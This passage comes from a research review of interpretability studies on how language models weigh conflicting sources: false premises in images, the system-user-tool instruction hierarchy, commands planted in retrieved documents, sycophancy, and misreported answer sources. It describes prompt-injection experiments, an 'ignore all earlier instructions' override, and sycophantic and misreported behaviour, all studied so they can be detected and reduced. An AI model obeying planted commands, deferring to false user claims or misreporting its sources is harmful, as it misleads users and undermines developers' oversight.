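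In five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the driving effects totaled about 1.5 times the resisting effects. The resisting effects were more concentrated, with the five strongest heads supplying 27% of their total, compared with 14% for the five strongest driving heads. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this imbalance helps explain why the image loses.

The larger total for driving heads may largely follow from the method. Copying every head from the neutral run would remove most of the premise's influence and so lower $L$. If the effects of single heads roughly add up, the driving effects must outweigh the resisting ones in any model the premise influences, including Qwen2.5-VL, which accepted the premise only 29% of the time. The concentration of the resisting effects does not follow from the method in this way.

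The ablations are stronger evidence. Setting the driving heads to zero lowered the hallucination rate in all five models, ablating the resisting heads raised it, and ablating random heads changed little. Jiang and colleagues also tried switching off the driving heads only when a probe on the resisting heads predicted that the prompt contained a conflict. The table gives hallucination rates on questions about absent objects and accuracy on the neutral questions.

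| Model | Unchanged | Driving heads ablated | Conditional ablation | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8% | 22.5% | 24.1% | 78.2% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5% | 25.9% | 26.4% | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4% | 22.4% | 26.2% | 71.9% | 70.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0% | 42.9% | 46.8% | 73.5% | 68.8% |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4% | 66.1% | 67.6% | 63.4% | 56.9% |

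The driving heads seem to respond to false premises in general. Jiang and colleagues selected them using questions about objects, but ablating them also reduced errors about attributes and relations by 3 to 32 percentage points, and errors on a second benchmark by 4 to 19. But the conditional version lowered accuracy on neutral questions by 4.7 points in InternVL3 and 6.5 in LLaVA. The probe may have produced false positives on these questions, or the same heads may also help the model process questions with true premises.

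## Experiments on conflicting instructions and retrieved text

If a system prompt asks for English and a user asks for French, neither request is false, and the model has to settle whose request counts. Developers want the instruction hierarchy, which ranks system over user and user over tool output, to decide this in advance. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, place earlier turns of the conversation between the user and tool output, and state the rule exactly. An instruction $i$ from a source of rank $\ell_i$ stays active unless a conflicting instruction comes from a higher rank:

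$$\text{active} = \{\,i : \text{no } j \text{ with } \ell_j \succ \ell_i \text{ conflicts with } i\,\}.$$

The rule can be difficult to apply because the same sentence can be an instruction or content, depending on what the user asks for. In one of their examples, the system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company, and an email in the user's inbox asks when the next model will be released. If the user wants a summary of the inbox, the email is content to report. If the user wants the emails answered, it becomes a request that the system prompt forbids granting.

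The conflict is therefore about permission as well as truth. A web page may be a reliable source on the capital of France but still lack the authority to set the language of the reply, so the model should use its facts without following its instructions. Models are worse at this than at ranking a system prompt above a user. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations. The system prompt prevailed over the user in 84.6% of cases on average, but the user prevailed over instructions planted in tool output in only 69.6%.

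### Position, role and label

Unlike a user message, a system prompt comes first, has its own chat role, and usually reads like a policy. *Position, Role or Label?* separates these differences by keeping the text of each instruction fixed and changing only how 14 open models receive it. The models followed the first of two conflicting instructions 72 to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23 to 63% of the time when each had its own message.

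In tasks about which tool to call or where to write a file, models followed a policy less often when it came first in the system message than when the same text came first in a labelled user message. The gap was 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in every model, with reasoning on or off. A model that ignores its system prompt may therefore be reacting to the text's position rather than to who wrote it.

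### Forty-one pairs of instructions

Balp-Straffon and colleagues ran the most detailed study of what happens inside a model when system and user instructions conflict. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions about format, language, wording and style, each with an automatic checker. They tested every pair with each instruction in both the system and user roles, using 50 tasks and 25 combinations of phrasing. All eight models obeyed an instruction at least 94% of the time when it was given alone. When two instructions conflicted, the models followed the system's instruction between 10% and 96% of the time.

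To isolate the effect of the system role, the researchers also put both instructions in one user message. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often models followed the system instruction when it had its own message than they followed the first instruction in the shared user message. The last column gives the share of replies to conflicting instructions that commented on the contradiction.

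| Model | Effect of the system channel | Pattern | Replies that comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +45 | Respects the hierarchy | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 | Respects the hierarchy | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +19 | Respects the hierarchy | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | +2 | No effect | 34.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −3 | No effect | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −15 | Against the hierarchy | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −26 | Against the hierarchy | 6.3% |
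| Llama-3.1-8B | −29 | Against the hierarchy | 5.9% |

The effect is about zero in Gemma-3-27B, as expected, because its chat format has no system role and merges the system text into the user's turn. This result is an unplanned check on the measure.

The negative values are harder to interpret, because the comparison changes the message boundary along with the role. In *Position, Role or Label?*, the first line lost 20 to 61 points when two lines were split between messages, even though neither was in the system role. That paper didn't test the Llama models, but a preference for the latest message could explain their results even if they don't disregard the system role. The positive values are more convincing, since the boundary would normally lower them.

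Compliance with the system prompt also depended on phrasing. When the user's message told the model to ignore all earlier instructions, the two Llamas followed the system prompt in at most 2% of cases, but compliance did not collapse in the three models that respect the hierarchy. An authoritative system prompt raised compliance by 27 points in gpt-oss-20b and hardly changed it in Llama-3.1-8B.

### How much a probe adds to a description of the prompt

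Balp-Straffon and colleagues chose Llama-3.1-8B for closer study because it followed the system least often. The best probe's balanced accuracy on that model was 0.97, compared with 0.80 for the *metadata baseline*, the classifier given only a description of the prompt. The baseline did well because some conflicts nearly always end the same way. The gap was similar in Qwen2.5-7B (0.95 and 0.75) and gpt-oss-20b (0.93 and 0.77).

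The baseline may still be too weak. It is a logistic classifier with separate inputs for the type of conflict, the two phrasings and which instruction the system gave, so it can only add up their effects. Suppose a model always answers in English when the system and user ask for different languages, English and Spanish. It then follows the system whenever the system asks for English and never when it asks for Spanish. Neither the type of conflict nor which instruction the system gave predicts the outcome alone, but the combination does. A probe can pick up such combinations from the activations without detecting any decision. A baseline with one input for each combination would show how much of the 17-point gap remains.

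Poor transfer between categories of conflict also counts against a general signal for "the system wins". In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on one category averaged 0.68 within that category and 0.50 (chance) on the others. In gpt-oss-20b, they averaged 0.65 and 0.56. The probes seem to learn mostly how particular kinds of conflict turn out.

### Why the best separator steers badly

The three probes in Llama-3.1-8B also point in quite different directions. If $\mu_+$ is the average activation when the system wins, $\mu_-$ the average when the user wins and $\Sigma$ the covariance within each group, two of them are

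$$\theta_{\text{means}} = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad \theta_{\text{mass}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

The third is logistic regression. The first two are nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.022.

A two-coordinate example shows how this can happen. Suppose the group averages differ by 2 on the first coordinate, where activations have a variance of 4, and by 0.2 on the second, where the variance is 0.01. The difference of means is $(2, 0.2)$. Dividing by the variances gives $(0.5, 20)$, which points almost entirely along the second coordinate. This direction is sensible for classification because the groups are two standard deviations apart on the second coordinate and only one apart on the first. But if later layers respond to the first coordinate, shifting activations along $(0.5, 20)$ will barely affect them.

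The steering results are consistent with this. Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on four of the 41 conflicts and excluded replies that were broken text from scoring. Without steering, 13.2% of the scored replies followed the system instruction. Adding $\theta_{\text{mass}}$ at layer 12, where it separated the outcomes better than any other direction, raised this only to 15.6%. They then trained a logistic probe on each of the four conflicts and averaged the probes' directions. Adding that average at layer 12 raised compliance to 39.5% at strength 5 and 53.0% at strength 7. At strength 5, steering with any single conflict's probe direction did not raise compliance above 26%. They did not report steering with the plain difference of means, which would have been a natural comparison.

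In a version of the same model, Minder and colleagues could reverse the choice between context and stored knowledge over a range of layers that also begins at layer 12. But it isn't clear that the averaged direction means "follow the system". It worked well when the system asked for plain text and the user for JSON (0.85), yet had almost no effect when the two requests were swapped. A vector that pushes towards plain text, whoever asks for it, would produce the same pattern. The effect was just as lopsided for the conflict between past and present tense.

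The automatic checkers add some doubt. The tense checker counted past-tense verbs, so it scored as a success a steered reply that had switched to the future tense and no longer answered the question. The researchers also tested the direction only on the four conflicts they had derived it from.

### Social authority and system authority

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025), an earlier study of the same model, has a similar ambiguity. It compared conflicts between system and user instructions with social conflicts inside one user message, such as rival instructions from a CEO and an intern or from a majority and a minority. The accuracy of probes predicting which instruction the model would follow rose steeply and levelled off near layer 10. The direction for system–user conflicts was nearly perpendicular to the directions for the social conflicts, which were similar to each other.

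Direct logit attribution gave a similar contrast. The majority's instruction contributed at least as much as the minority's to the first word of the reply on 71% of prompts, while the system's instruction contributed at least as much as the user's on only 6.5%. On a quarter of the system–user prompts, the two instructions pushed that word's logit in opposite directions, which Zeng calls conflict detection. That label overstates the result, since two inputs can push a logit in opposite directions without any component detecting the conflict.

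Zeng then tried to give the system's instructions the same influence as a majority by adding a vector at layer 12, the difference between the two kinds of conflict. The test question was about the capital of China, and either the system or the user asked for fewer than five words while the other asked for more than thirty. Replies got shorter regardless of which one asked for the short answer. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of role, but it may simply shorten replies, as random vectors of the same magnitude sometimes did.

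In a follow-up, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) edit what attention heads copy rather than add a direction. They look for heads in which the user's instruction contributes more than the system's to the first output token, then enlarge the information those heads copy from the system's words and shrink what they copy from the user's. On simple prompts, this raised compliance with the system's instruction from 6.8% to 83.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 10.1% to 74.2% in Qwen2.5-7B.

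The edit also worked when Zeng and colleagues used it against the more authoritative speaker in a single user message. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of replies that followed that speaker fell from 42.1% to 14.9%. The edit therefore amplifies whichever text the experimenter selects. This is strong evidence that these heads carry instructions to the answer, but it is little evidence about whether the model ranks the sources itself.

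### Swapping the words that differ

Researchers can also patch activations at the instruction's own words, but doing this before layer 1 is equivalent to editing the prompt. Suppose two prompts differ only in one word, "London" or "Rome". Before layer 1, the two runs differ only in the vector at that word, so copying the vector from one run into the other makes every later layer compute exactly what it computed for the other prompt. This patch has its full effect in any model whose answer depends on the word, so an early peak in a plot of patching effect by layer is not evidence of where the model decides.

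In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) use prompts that list two facts, such as "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", then name the one to return. In three Llama models, swapping the state at the named field in the early layers usually changed the answer. The effect dropped to almost nothing at a layer they call the onset, which they find by fitting a single step to the curve of the effect across layers.

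Only the drop is informative, because it shows that later positions have by then received the information they need from the word. Patching the answer position in Llama-3.1-8B confirmed this, with almost no effect before the onset and a growing effect afterwards. The onset is therefore closely related to transfer depth, and is better described as where the model has finished reading the instruction than as where it begins to follow it.

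As a control, Pola and Balasubramanian swapped the states of words in the list of facts between the two prompts, which never changed an answer. The swap couldn't have had any effect, because those words are identical in both prompts and come before the instruction, so each state was replaced with an identical one. Swapping the states of unchanged words after the instruction would test whether those words carry it onward.

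### Commands inside documents

To handle retrieved text, a model first has to keep track of where the text came from. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes to tell which role's tags surrounded a passage. They wrapped the same neutral web text in each role's tags, so the probes could learn only from the tags. They then placed real user messages in tool tags. In four models, the probes still assigned 76 to 88% probability to "user" and never more than 20% to "tool". The text's style affected the probes' output more than the tags did from the early layers onwards.

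If so, part of the failure happens at the document's words, long before any information reaches the answer position. The model may still represent the tag, however, because the probe learned only one direction from neutral prose, and a strong style can mask the tag along that direction while leaving it readable elsewhere. Training a second probe on text in which style and tag vary independently would test whether this happens.

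Detecting a planted command is also different from predicting whether the model will obey it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five internal measures on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, using 2,000 prompts with planted commands and 1,000 harmless ones per model. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing planted commands from harmless prompts, separately for commands the model followed and commands it ignored.

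| Measure | Qwen, followed | Qwen, ignored | Gemma, followed | Gemma, ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention drawn away from the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Probe for exposure to a planted command | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Probe for system-like text | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Probe for a planted command at the last token | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
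| Concepts that the model could put into words | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

The attention measure is best on commands that the model followed, which makes sense because the model has to draw on a command to carry it out. The last-token probe is best on commands that the model ignored. But the followed and ignored commands are different texts, and blatant commands may be easy both to detect and to resist. That would explain the probe's result even if both measures track the same thing.

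In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five models the role of a customer service agent and then sent requests to abandon it. When a model complied, they patched the state at the last prompt token, replacing it with the average state from runs in which the model had refused. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, patching had little effect up to layer 18 but reversed about 90% of the outcomes at layer 24. Across the models, the most effective layer to patch was between 63 and 91% of the way through the network, although a probe could detect these requests from layer 1.

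Replacing only layer 24's attention output or only its feed-forward output reversed 21% of outcomes, so most of the signal was already in the residual stream before that layer. The model therefore doesn't decide at layer 24, despite the paper's title, and Wen and colleagues call the layer a leverage point. A late peak would also be expected from patching only the last token, as in the image experiments.

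One control uses prompts that the model sometimes obeyed and sometimes refused. Patching in the average refusal state raised the refusal rate from 57% to 93%, while patching in the average compliant state left it nearly unchanged at 54%. Without patching, the state at the end of a given prompt is the same on every run, because random sampling starts only with the first output token. For these prompts, that state sets the probability of refusal, and the sampled tokens then determine whether a particular run ends in refusal.

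The method worked less well on commands inside retrieved text. On 600 such prompts, the average refusal state reversed at most 43.3% of the compliant cases, and a random vector of the same size did equally well. On a separate set of 44 compliant cases, the refusal state taken from the customer service requests reversed 95.5% at layer 24. But it made the model refuse, when the right response to a planted command is usually to carry on with the user's task. The patch may therefore cause refusals without restoring the order of authority among instructions.

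### Decisions that span many forward passes

All the experiments so far look for the decision in one forward pass, but a reasoning model runs hundreds of passes before it answers. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) found that this extra computation affects which source the model follows. On conflicts between sources, Qwen3-8B scored 25% without reasoning, 35% with it, and 46% when the prompt also asked it to consider how the instructions relate. Training the model to consider this raised the score to 63%.

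Kariyappa and Suh use the written reasoning to find where the process fails. They distinguish three failures:

- **Identification:** the reasoning omits or misstates an instruction that matters.
- **Resolution:** it mentions the instructions but ranks them wrongly or misses the conflict.
- **Realisation:** it reaches the right conclusion, and the reply violates it anyway.

A separate language model assigned each failure to the first stage that broke down. The researchers also inserted up to eight harmless exchanges between the system prompt and the conflicting request. On rules about format and wording, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B failed mostly at resolution in short conversations and at identification in longer ones. On safety rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mainly at realisation. In one realisation failure, the system prompt defined a secret code and banned it from the reply. The model noted the ban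 in its reasoning but still included the code when its reply rewrote the system prompt as pseudocode.

Written reasoning is an imperfect record of a model's computation, and Kariyappa and Suh treat it only as evidence. A model might detect an instruction without writing about it, and their analysis would count this as a failure to identify the instruction.

In their language test, the system prompt told Gemma-4-31B-IT to respond only in English, and the last message asked it to rewrite its previous reply in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when one harmless exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. Yet when asked directly whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it answered almost perfectly at every length, so it could detect the conflict even when it didn't follow the system prompt.

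The conflict could therefore be identified from the conversation throughout, but the model may not have detected it while writing French. The direct question told the model what to look for and gave it new forward passes in which to look.

Patching also has less effect when models reason. In Qwen3-4B, patching the best layer reversed 21% of outcomes with reasoning on, compared with about 90% with it off. In tasks where an agent acts over several steps, Wen and colleagues' patches did no better than random vectors at any layer. Once a model has written "the system prompt takes priority", those words are available from the first layer of every later pass, so the model can still reach the same conclusion after a patch replaces one state at the end of the prompt. An experimenter would first have to find the step at which the reasoning settles the conflict, then look for a layer.

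## Experiments on user claims that contradict stored knowledge

A user who writes "I believe the right answer is B" gives no instruction or evidence, yet models often switch to B. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for it: the user gives a cue that invites agreement, the response moves towards the cue, and the model gives up independent judgement in doing so. By this definition, a model that would have answered B anyway isn't sycophantic, and a sycophantic answer can be true.

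Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use the narrower term *factual sycophancy* for a model shifting towards a mistaken belief that the user states without support. They judge a revision by the support available when the model makes it, not by whether the new answer is right. By this standard, a model is justified in following a misprint in a respected textbook but not in adopting a user's lucky guess.

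### A turning point near layer 19

*When Truth Is Overridden* tested seven models with about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The user's stated belief always named a wrong option, chosen at random. The models picked that option 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates include questions that a model couldn't answer unaided, so not every agreement with the user overrode stored knowledge.

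The researchers then applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At each layer they gave every option $x$ a *Decision Score*, which places its logit $l_x$ on a scale from the lowest to the highest logit among the four options:

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\text{low}}}{l_{\text{high}} - l_{\text{low}}}.$$

The top-ranked option scores 1 and the bottom-ranked option scores 0. In Llama, the scores with and without the user's opinion were similar in layers 1 to 10, then separated between layers 16 and 19. The correct option scored higher when the opinion was absent, and the user's option scored higher when it was present. According to the study, the turning point is at about layer 19 of 32 in Llama (relative depth 0.59) and layer 22 of 28 in Qwen (0.79).

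The score shows the order and relative spacing of the options' logits but not how much more probable one option is than another. Logits of 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.4 give scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and so do logits of 10, 11, 12 and 14. The top option is 1.2 times as probable as the second in the first case and 7.4 times as probable in the other.

A second measurement uses KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to compare the lens's full output distributions with and without the opinion. The divergence stays near zero until late in the network and then rises sharply. The paper puts Llama's peak at layer 23 in one place and layer 32 in another. The researchers infer two stages, a shift in the preferred output followed by a deeper change in the representation. But both measurements come from the same lens, whose probabilities are usually spread thinly over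 the vocabulary until late layers, so the delay may only reflect when those probabilities concentrate on a few tokens.

The patching test doesn't confirm the turning point either, because the researchers patched layer 32 in Llama and layer 27 in Qwen. Inserting the state from a run without the opinion reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. But layer 32 is Llama's last, so the swap would work whichever layer the opinion had taken effect in. Chen and colleagues' more informative patches on the same model began to undo the user's influence around layer 12, well before the turning point.

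### Overridden, or never preferred?

In the paper's curves, the correct option never builds up a strong lead when the prompt contains an opinion, although the title suggests that the model first prefers the correct answer and then abandons it. The researchers write that the opinion prevents a preference that would otherwise develop. Chen and colleagues' lens readings are consistent with this, since all four options stayed near chance until after layer 16.

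But these are averages, and Llama followed the user on only about half of the questions. If the correct option led at layer 17 and lost at layer 20 on a tenth of the questions, the average would barely change. Researchers could check for such reversals by counting the questions on which the correct option leads for several layers and then loses. As a baseline, they could do the same count for wrong options that the user hadn't mentioned.

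Even if the correct option never leads, the model may have recalled the fact in a form that the lens can't read. "Overridden" is accurate only in the weaker sense that the model would have answered correctly without the user's opinion.

### Sycophancy as ordinary updating

Shapira and colleagues argue that researchers have overemphasized the user's approval. In their view, models revise their answers in response to all kinds of information in the prompt, and factual sycophancy is the case where a model gives an unsupported assertion too much weight. They tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra on questions that each model had answered correctly, adding a claim in favour of a plausible wrong option.

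Claims from experts, reference works and lookup tools influenced the models more than the user's belief did. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt listed a higher past accuracy for it (20%, 50% or 90%). When a professor and the user named different wrong options, models that changed their answer sided with the professor more often than with the user.

In another test, the prompt said either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases, and separate checks showed that the models could distinguish them. This is evidence against a deliberate attempt to please the user, but both prompts also said that only factual correctness would count. A habit of agreeing with users, learned from human approval, might also persist when the user won't see the answer.

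Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, challenged three families of open models after they had correctly answered mathematical and medical questions. The base models, which had no instruction or preference training, switched to a wrong answer in 59 to 78% of exchanges, compared with 43 to 68% for the finished models. Training on human approval therefore can't be the only cause of the switching, although base models may also hold their answers less firmly.

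To look for a shared mechanism, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two open models. If $\ell$ is the loss on a sycophantic reply, removing a weight $w$ changes it by approximately

$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}.$$

A large positive value means that removing the weight should make the reply less likely. The researchers excluded the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and general instructions, then ranked the rest by this value. They tested the pruned models on claims from reliable sources, which they hadn't used to choose the weights. The table shows how far each claim moved the log-odds in the direction it supported, before and after pruning.

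| Claim | Llama-3.1-8B, user | Llama-3.1-8B, reliable source | Qwen2.5-7B, user | Qwen2.5-7B, reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right option after a wrong answer | 5.9 → 3.0 | 6.1 → 2.9 | 19.1 → 13.3 | 24.9 → 18.7 |
| Doubts a wrong answer | 1.6 → 1.3 | 1.8 → 1.6 | 11.7 → 7.6 | 17.2 → 11.3 |
| Names a wrong option after a right answer | 5.6 → 3.6 | 6.5 → 3.9 | 16.4 → 9.4 | 25.0 → 15.9 |
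| Doubts a right answer | 3.3 → 3.0 | 4.2 → 3.7 | 14.1 → 8.5 | 22.6 → 13.4 |

Performance on unrelated tasks stayed close to the original, and removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect on sycophancy. In Llama, pruning reduced the influence of correct suggestions from reliable sources by 53%, but that of the user's false suggestions by only 35%. In Qwen, the reductions were 25% and 42%, respectively. Reducing sycophancy this way therefore also makes a model harder to correct.

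The shared weights may help the model copy a named option rather than weigh evidence, though. That would explain why pruning in Llama mostly affected claims that name an option, while doubts lost only 11 to 17% of their effect. Copying is a poorer explanation for Qwen, where doubts lost 34 to 41%. When the researchers selected weights using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 matched the original set. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave 70 to 85% overlap, so the mechanisms seem only partly shared.

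### Evidence against the updating account

The strongest counter-evidence comes from the same paper. One set of prompts expressed a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said B", which gives no reason to think that B is true, so a model that was only weighing evidence should ignore it. On questions from the two datasets used for pruning, the original Qwen model gave way to wishes 73.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for ordinary statements of belief or doubt. Llama gave way to both about equally often, at 57.7% for wishes and 57.4% for ordinary statements.

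The frontier models also followed an unsupported claim more often when the user stated it as their own than when the user attributed it to a friend or another person. Neither version offers much evidence, so the user's own endorsement seems to have some extra influence.

Older models give mixed results on whether a user's own belief sways them more than an expert's. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, the seven models followed a belief introduced with a bare "I believe" 63.7% of the time on average, but followed one attributed to an expert in the third person only 48% of the time. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found the opposite with different wording. When Qwen2.5-7B answered directly, "A Stanford professor suggests ..." displaced 84% of its correct answers, while "I think the answer might be ..." displaced 38%.

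*When Truth Is Overridden* also concludes that models don't represent expertise, because a user's claim to be a beginner or an expert made little difference. But when the prompt described someone else, replacing a beginner with an expert raised agreement from 24% to 35% in Llama and from 23% to 34% in Qwen, so these models can evidently use information about expertise in some prompts.

In a Bayesian analysis cited by Yang and colleagues, Atwell and colleagues argue that rational updating alone doesn't explain sycophancy. This is consistent with the account by Shapira and colleagues, who describe sycophancy as giving a claim too much weight. Their account covers only factual questions. Pruning had no consistent effect on flattering feedback or on excessive validation of a user's feelings and moral views.

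The experiments show that models defer to sources other than the user, so a theory based only on approval is incomplete. But the models' response to wishes is hard to describe as updating on evidence. In the open models, part of the effect may be a general tendency to give whatever answer the prompt names.

### How the preference changes during reasoning

Feng and colleagues compared direct answers with answers that followed written reasoning. The table shows how often six models switched from a correct answer to the user's suggestion.

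| Model | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% |

Reasoning helped every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which became more sycophantic. To track the change inside the three open models, the researchers divided each model's reasoning into ten equal segments. At each step, they used a tuned lens to compute the margin, which is the logit of the answer the model gave without any suggestion minus the logit of the suggested answer.

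They sorted runs by whether the model followed the suggestion when it answered directly and whether it did so after reasoning. The average margin moved from the suggested answer to the original one when reasoning corrected the answer, and in the opposite direction when reasoning introduced the error. The preference for the suggested answer grew stronger in runs that were sycophantic both times, and the margin stayed stable in runs that were sycophantic neither time.

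Feng and colleagues conclude that the input doesn't determine the outcome in advance. The curves give limited support for this, because sorting runs by their final answer largely sets where each average ends. The models also always chose the most probable next token, so the prompt determined the entire reasoning text and the outcome, even if the lens didn't show that outcome yet. A better test would stop the reasoning at each segment, sample many random continuations and find when most of them begin to reach the same answer.

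The model rarely explains the change in its written text. In most of the corrected runs, it never mentioned the suggestion. When it ended with a wrong suggested answer on a question with a known answer, the most common pattern was reasoning that supported another answer, or none, followed by an abrupt jump to the suggestion. This resembles the failures that Kariyappa and Suh place at the realisation stage, where the reply contradicts the reasoning before it. In such runs, the decisive change may happen only in the last few tokens.

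### Layers for increasing and reducing sycophancy

A direction that separates sycophantic answers from independent ones may work better at one layer when added to a model's activations and at another when subtracted. Yang and colleagues computed such a direction at every layer from 450 questions about politics, philosophy and language research, in which the user first states an opinion. They subtracted the average activation for answers that disagree with the user from the average for answers that agree. They then added or subtracted multiples of this direction at one layer at a time.

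The table shows the layers, numbered from 0, with the largest changes in the log-odds of agreeing. The last two columns show changes in a 100-point sycophancy rating of free-form replies to 20 other prompts, using the strongest steering at the layer where steering reduced agreement most.

| Model | Largest increase | Largest decrease | Replies, steered towards agreement | Replies, steered against it |
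|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | +0.19 at layer 16 | −1.33 at layer 15 | +26.5 | −6.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | +0.09 at layers 25 and 26 | −0.76 at layer 13 | +0.8 | −11.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +0.21 at layer 28 | −0.93 at layer 12 | +20.2 | −5.2 |

The best layers for the two purposes are far apart in OLMo and Tülu but adjacent in SmolLM3. This doesn't establish separate mechanisms for agreeing and resisting, because the increases are small, and OLMo's peak of 0.09 barely exceeds the 0.08 found at several other layers. In free-form replies, SmolLM3 and Tülu also became much more sycophantic when steered at the layers that had seemed best for reducing agreement.

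The multiple-choice test was also flawed because strong steering towards sycophancy made the models answer "Agree" more often in general, although siding with the user meant answering "Disagree" on a third of the items. Yang and colleagues say that an effect on the answer letters dominates the measure at the layers they selected. The direction can make models more sycophantic, but the exact layers in the table may depend more on the test than on the network.

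### Reporting where an answer came from

A user could also ask the model which source it used. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied how four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answer that question. When a model is told to use relevant documents and is given one that says "The capital of France is Tokyo", it answers "Tokyo" and later reports "context" as its source. When the document is irrelevant, it answers "Paris" and reports "knowledge".

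As a model processes a conversation, it saves a key and a value vector for each token at every layer. Later tokens read this store, the *KV cache*, through attention. The researchers edited the cache after the model had answered but before they asked about the source:

1. They deleted the document's entries or replaced them with those of another document. No report changed in any of the four models, although the models could quote the replacement.
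2. They took two runs with the same question and the same answer, such as "Paris", but different documents and source reports. They copied the question and answer entries from one run into the other. Every report followed the copied entries.
3. In the two smaller models, they steered the saved values for the question and answer along a direction learned from supporting and irrelevant documents. At one strength, this reversed 98.9 to 100% of the reports, compared with at most 1.1% for random directions.

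The model's report therefore relies on information it stored at the question and answer positions while answering, not on rereading the document. Applying the same direction while the model was answering also changed the source of the answer. When pushed towards stored knowledge, 51 to 71% of answers switched to it, and when pushed towards the document, 73 to 85% did, even though the instructions favoured the other source. The edits covered all layers, so they don't show where in the network this information arises.

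These experiments do not measure how often such reports are accurate. The researchers kept only runs in which the answer and the report were already as expected, which excluded up to 8% of runs in most conditions and nearly a fifth in one. The expected report may also not match the source the model used. If the document says Paris is the capital, the expected report is "context", but the model might have recalled Paris without using the document. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that the stored information may indicate whether the document contained an answer, whether the model used it, or both.

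The Tokyo case is clearer because a model that knows the true capital would get "Tokyo" only from the document. When a document agrees with stored knowledge, either source may be enough, so the question of whether the model used context or knowledge may have no single correct answer.

### False answers, false accounts and dishonesty

If a model agrees with a user that London is the capital of France, its answer is false whatever happened inside the network. If it adds that it remembered this from training, it also gives a false account of its source. A model can also give a false account of where it got a true answer. Afendulev and colleagues caused this by editing the cache of a model that had taken "Tokyo" from the document. After the edit, the model reported "knowledge" as its source. The edit explains the false report, so there is no need to assume the model intended to mislead.

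Dishonesty ordinarily means asserting something one believes to be false, usually to make someone else believe it. Showing that a model is dishonest therefore requires evidence of what it treats as true when it answers, and a readable "Paris" in a middle layer isn't enough. In the eight-layer network, Paris leads for three layers only because stored knowledge enters the sum before the context does. The same lead could appear in a model that went on to treat the document as more reliable.

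Feng and colleagues call some of the justifications in their study deceptive, but a flawed justification is weak evidence of deception. An abrupt jump to the user's answer could equally come from poor reasoning or from a late pull towards the option the user named.

The audience test by Shapira and colleagues is more relevant because it compares what a model tells the user with what it tells someone else. It found little difference. A stronger test would also check whether the model acts on the answer it gave. After the model agrees that London is the capital of France, researchers could ask it to plan a visit to the French parliament. If it booked the trip to Paris while still telling the user that London was the capital, that would be better evidence of dishonesty than a lens reading at any layer.

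## Tests of whether switch points are good places to intervene

A layer where patching reverses the choice of source looks like a natural place to make a model more reliable. Before relying on such a site, an experimenter should check four things:

- Changing the site has more effect than the same kind of change at random sites of equal size.
- The effect carries over to prompts that played no part in choosing the site.
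- The model's other abilities survive, including its answers when the sources agree.
- The model gives more correct answers overall when either source may be wrong.

The last item is a different goal from the one most experiments on source use measure, which is making a model follow one source more often.

### Locating a fact and editing it

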